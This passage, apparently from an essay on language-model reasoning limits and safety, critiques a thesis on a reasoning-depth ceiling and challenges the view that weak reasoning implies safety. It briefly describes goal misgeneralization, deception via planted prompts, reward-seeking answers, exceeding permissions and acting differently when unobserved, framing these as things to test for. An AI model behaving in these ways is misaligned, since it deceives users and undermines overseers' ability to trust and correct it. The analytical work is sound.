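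Even a perfect checker verifies only the statement it is given. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list and has a proof assistant verify that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a solver may produce a hospital rota that meets every stated constraint but puts a nurse on duty for ten nights in a row, because nobody specified a limit.

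Someone who understands the purpose of the task still has to read its exact statement, which is usually far easier than reading the solution. If the model writes the statement as well as the solution, one misunderstanding can affect both the answer and the check. For some tasks, such as giving sensible advice to a grieving friend, nobody can write an exact statement.

### Limits as design rules

Some researchers hope that theory can show in advance when a system needs outside help. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, proposes turning impossibility results into engineering rules. To qualify, a result must provide a limit that designers can calculate from known properties of the system, the consequences of exceeding that limit, and an alternative.

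Guo's main example is a critical depth of reasoning, d*, beyond which accuracy collapses. Estimates of d* across twelve models range from 19 to 31. The rule is to use ordinary chain of thought up to d*, compare several independent attempts between d* and 2d*, and hand anything deeper to an outside tool.

The thesis's general idea is sound, since a proof that no single pass can track a long series of swaps is a good reason to have the model write out its steps or run a program. But the thesis claims too much for its main example. The abstract describes a ceiling "set by architecture alone" that no training can move, while the derivation assumes, among other things, that certain errors inside the network are roughly independent. The values come from a curve fitted to models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Guo accepts that the constant could differ for other models and tasks.

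The units are also inconsistent. The formal definition measures depth as the number of written tokens multiplied by the number of layers, so a 32-layer model would exceed a limit of 27 with its first token. The experiments measure depth by the number of digits in a sum, the length of a proof or the length of a path. In those units, the fitted formula gives a limit of only about 40 even for a network with 100 layers and 20,000 numbers at each position. GPT-5 managed 2,100 steps on Sinha and colleagues' running totals, which are a different task but make a general ceiling of about 40 hard to accept. Guo's separate bound on planning was also far from practice, allowing plans of 89 steps in a case where the models managed fewer than two.

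A system can be unreliable even outside the cases where an impossibility result shows it must fail. In Guo's example, an assistant answers legal questions in 12 steps, well within its horizon, but with a 3 per cent error rate per step it still gets 31 per cent of the answers wrong. Guo recommends redundant checking, which would reduce this to 3.2 per cent if the attempts failed independently. The measured figure was 4.7 per cent because the attempts did not fail independently.

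### "It cannot reason, so it is not dangerous"

Some researchers have also taken doubts about these systems' reasoning as reassurance about their safety. Darwiche wrote in 2017 that recent progress was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios". Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argued in 2025 that their account of context-directed extrapolation should calm fears that language models will develop goals of their own.

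Darwiche accepts that even limited AI can pose many risks through automation, which he compares with the introduction of autopilots and cash machines. He wants policy and regulation to deal with those risks. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues exclude AI agents from their account and do not claim that all future AI will be harmless.

A system needs competence, but not understanding, to cause harm. A computer virus understands nothing and can still shut down a hospital. If Block's table of conversations contained working instructions for making a poison, they would be as dangerous as instructions from a chemist. Safety therefore depends less on whether a system "really" reasons than on what it can do and what it has access to.

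A system's skills can also carry over to new conditions when the intended aim does not. Suppose an agent learns a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The rewards fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, just as a training set of even numbers fitted two rules for copying. If someone moves the coin, the agent may still jump every obstacle skilfully but head for the right-hand end instead of the coin. Because it keeps its skills, it would do more damage than an agent that had lost them too.

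Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that a model guided by examples in its prompt cannot gain agency, because its actions are always limited to the user's input. That describes a chatbot better than an agent, whose input also includes web pages, messages and the results of its own earlier actions. They also point out that studies of deception use prompts to simulate intent. This is a fair objection to the claim that models deceive spontaneously, but such a prompt can also come from a malicious user or a planted document.

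A narrower version of the argument works. If a system cannot carry out an essential step of a particular harm, it cannot cause that harm alone. But the argument needs strong evidence of inability, and a poor score may reflect a poor test. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The evidence also goes out of date. Darwiche's doubts about school science questions lasted about two years, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues' claim that models cannot apply a procedure to a truly new problem is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026. A safety case based on inability therefore needs new tests for each new model and each tool added to it.

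### From good reasoning to trust

A system that reasons very well is not necessarily trustworthy, even if we consider only accuracy. Astra solved one Erdős problem on every attempt but never solved most of the others in the same test, so its success on one problem did not predict success on the rest. Valid reasoning can also start from a false premise. For example, a model that reasons perfectly from an outdated drug label can recommend the wrong dose.

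Trust also depends on a system's goals, not just its accuracy. Reasoning helps a system pursue any goal, good or bad, just as it helps a fraudster deceive people. A system that can work out what is right may still not act on it, because knowing what people want is different from trying to provide it. For example, a model could predict perfectly which answer its user would approve of on reflection and still give the answer that received more reward in training.

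Better reasoning makes some failures less likely. For example, the models that reasoned in writing recovered from earlier mistakes. But better reasoning can also make the remaining failures harder to find, because it takes an expert to spot a mistake in an expert-looking argument. Evidence about a system's aims has to come from other tests, such as whether it stays within its permissions when exceeding them would help it finish the task, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody appears to be watching.
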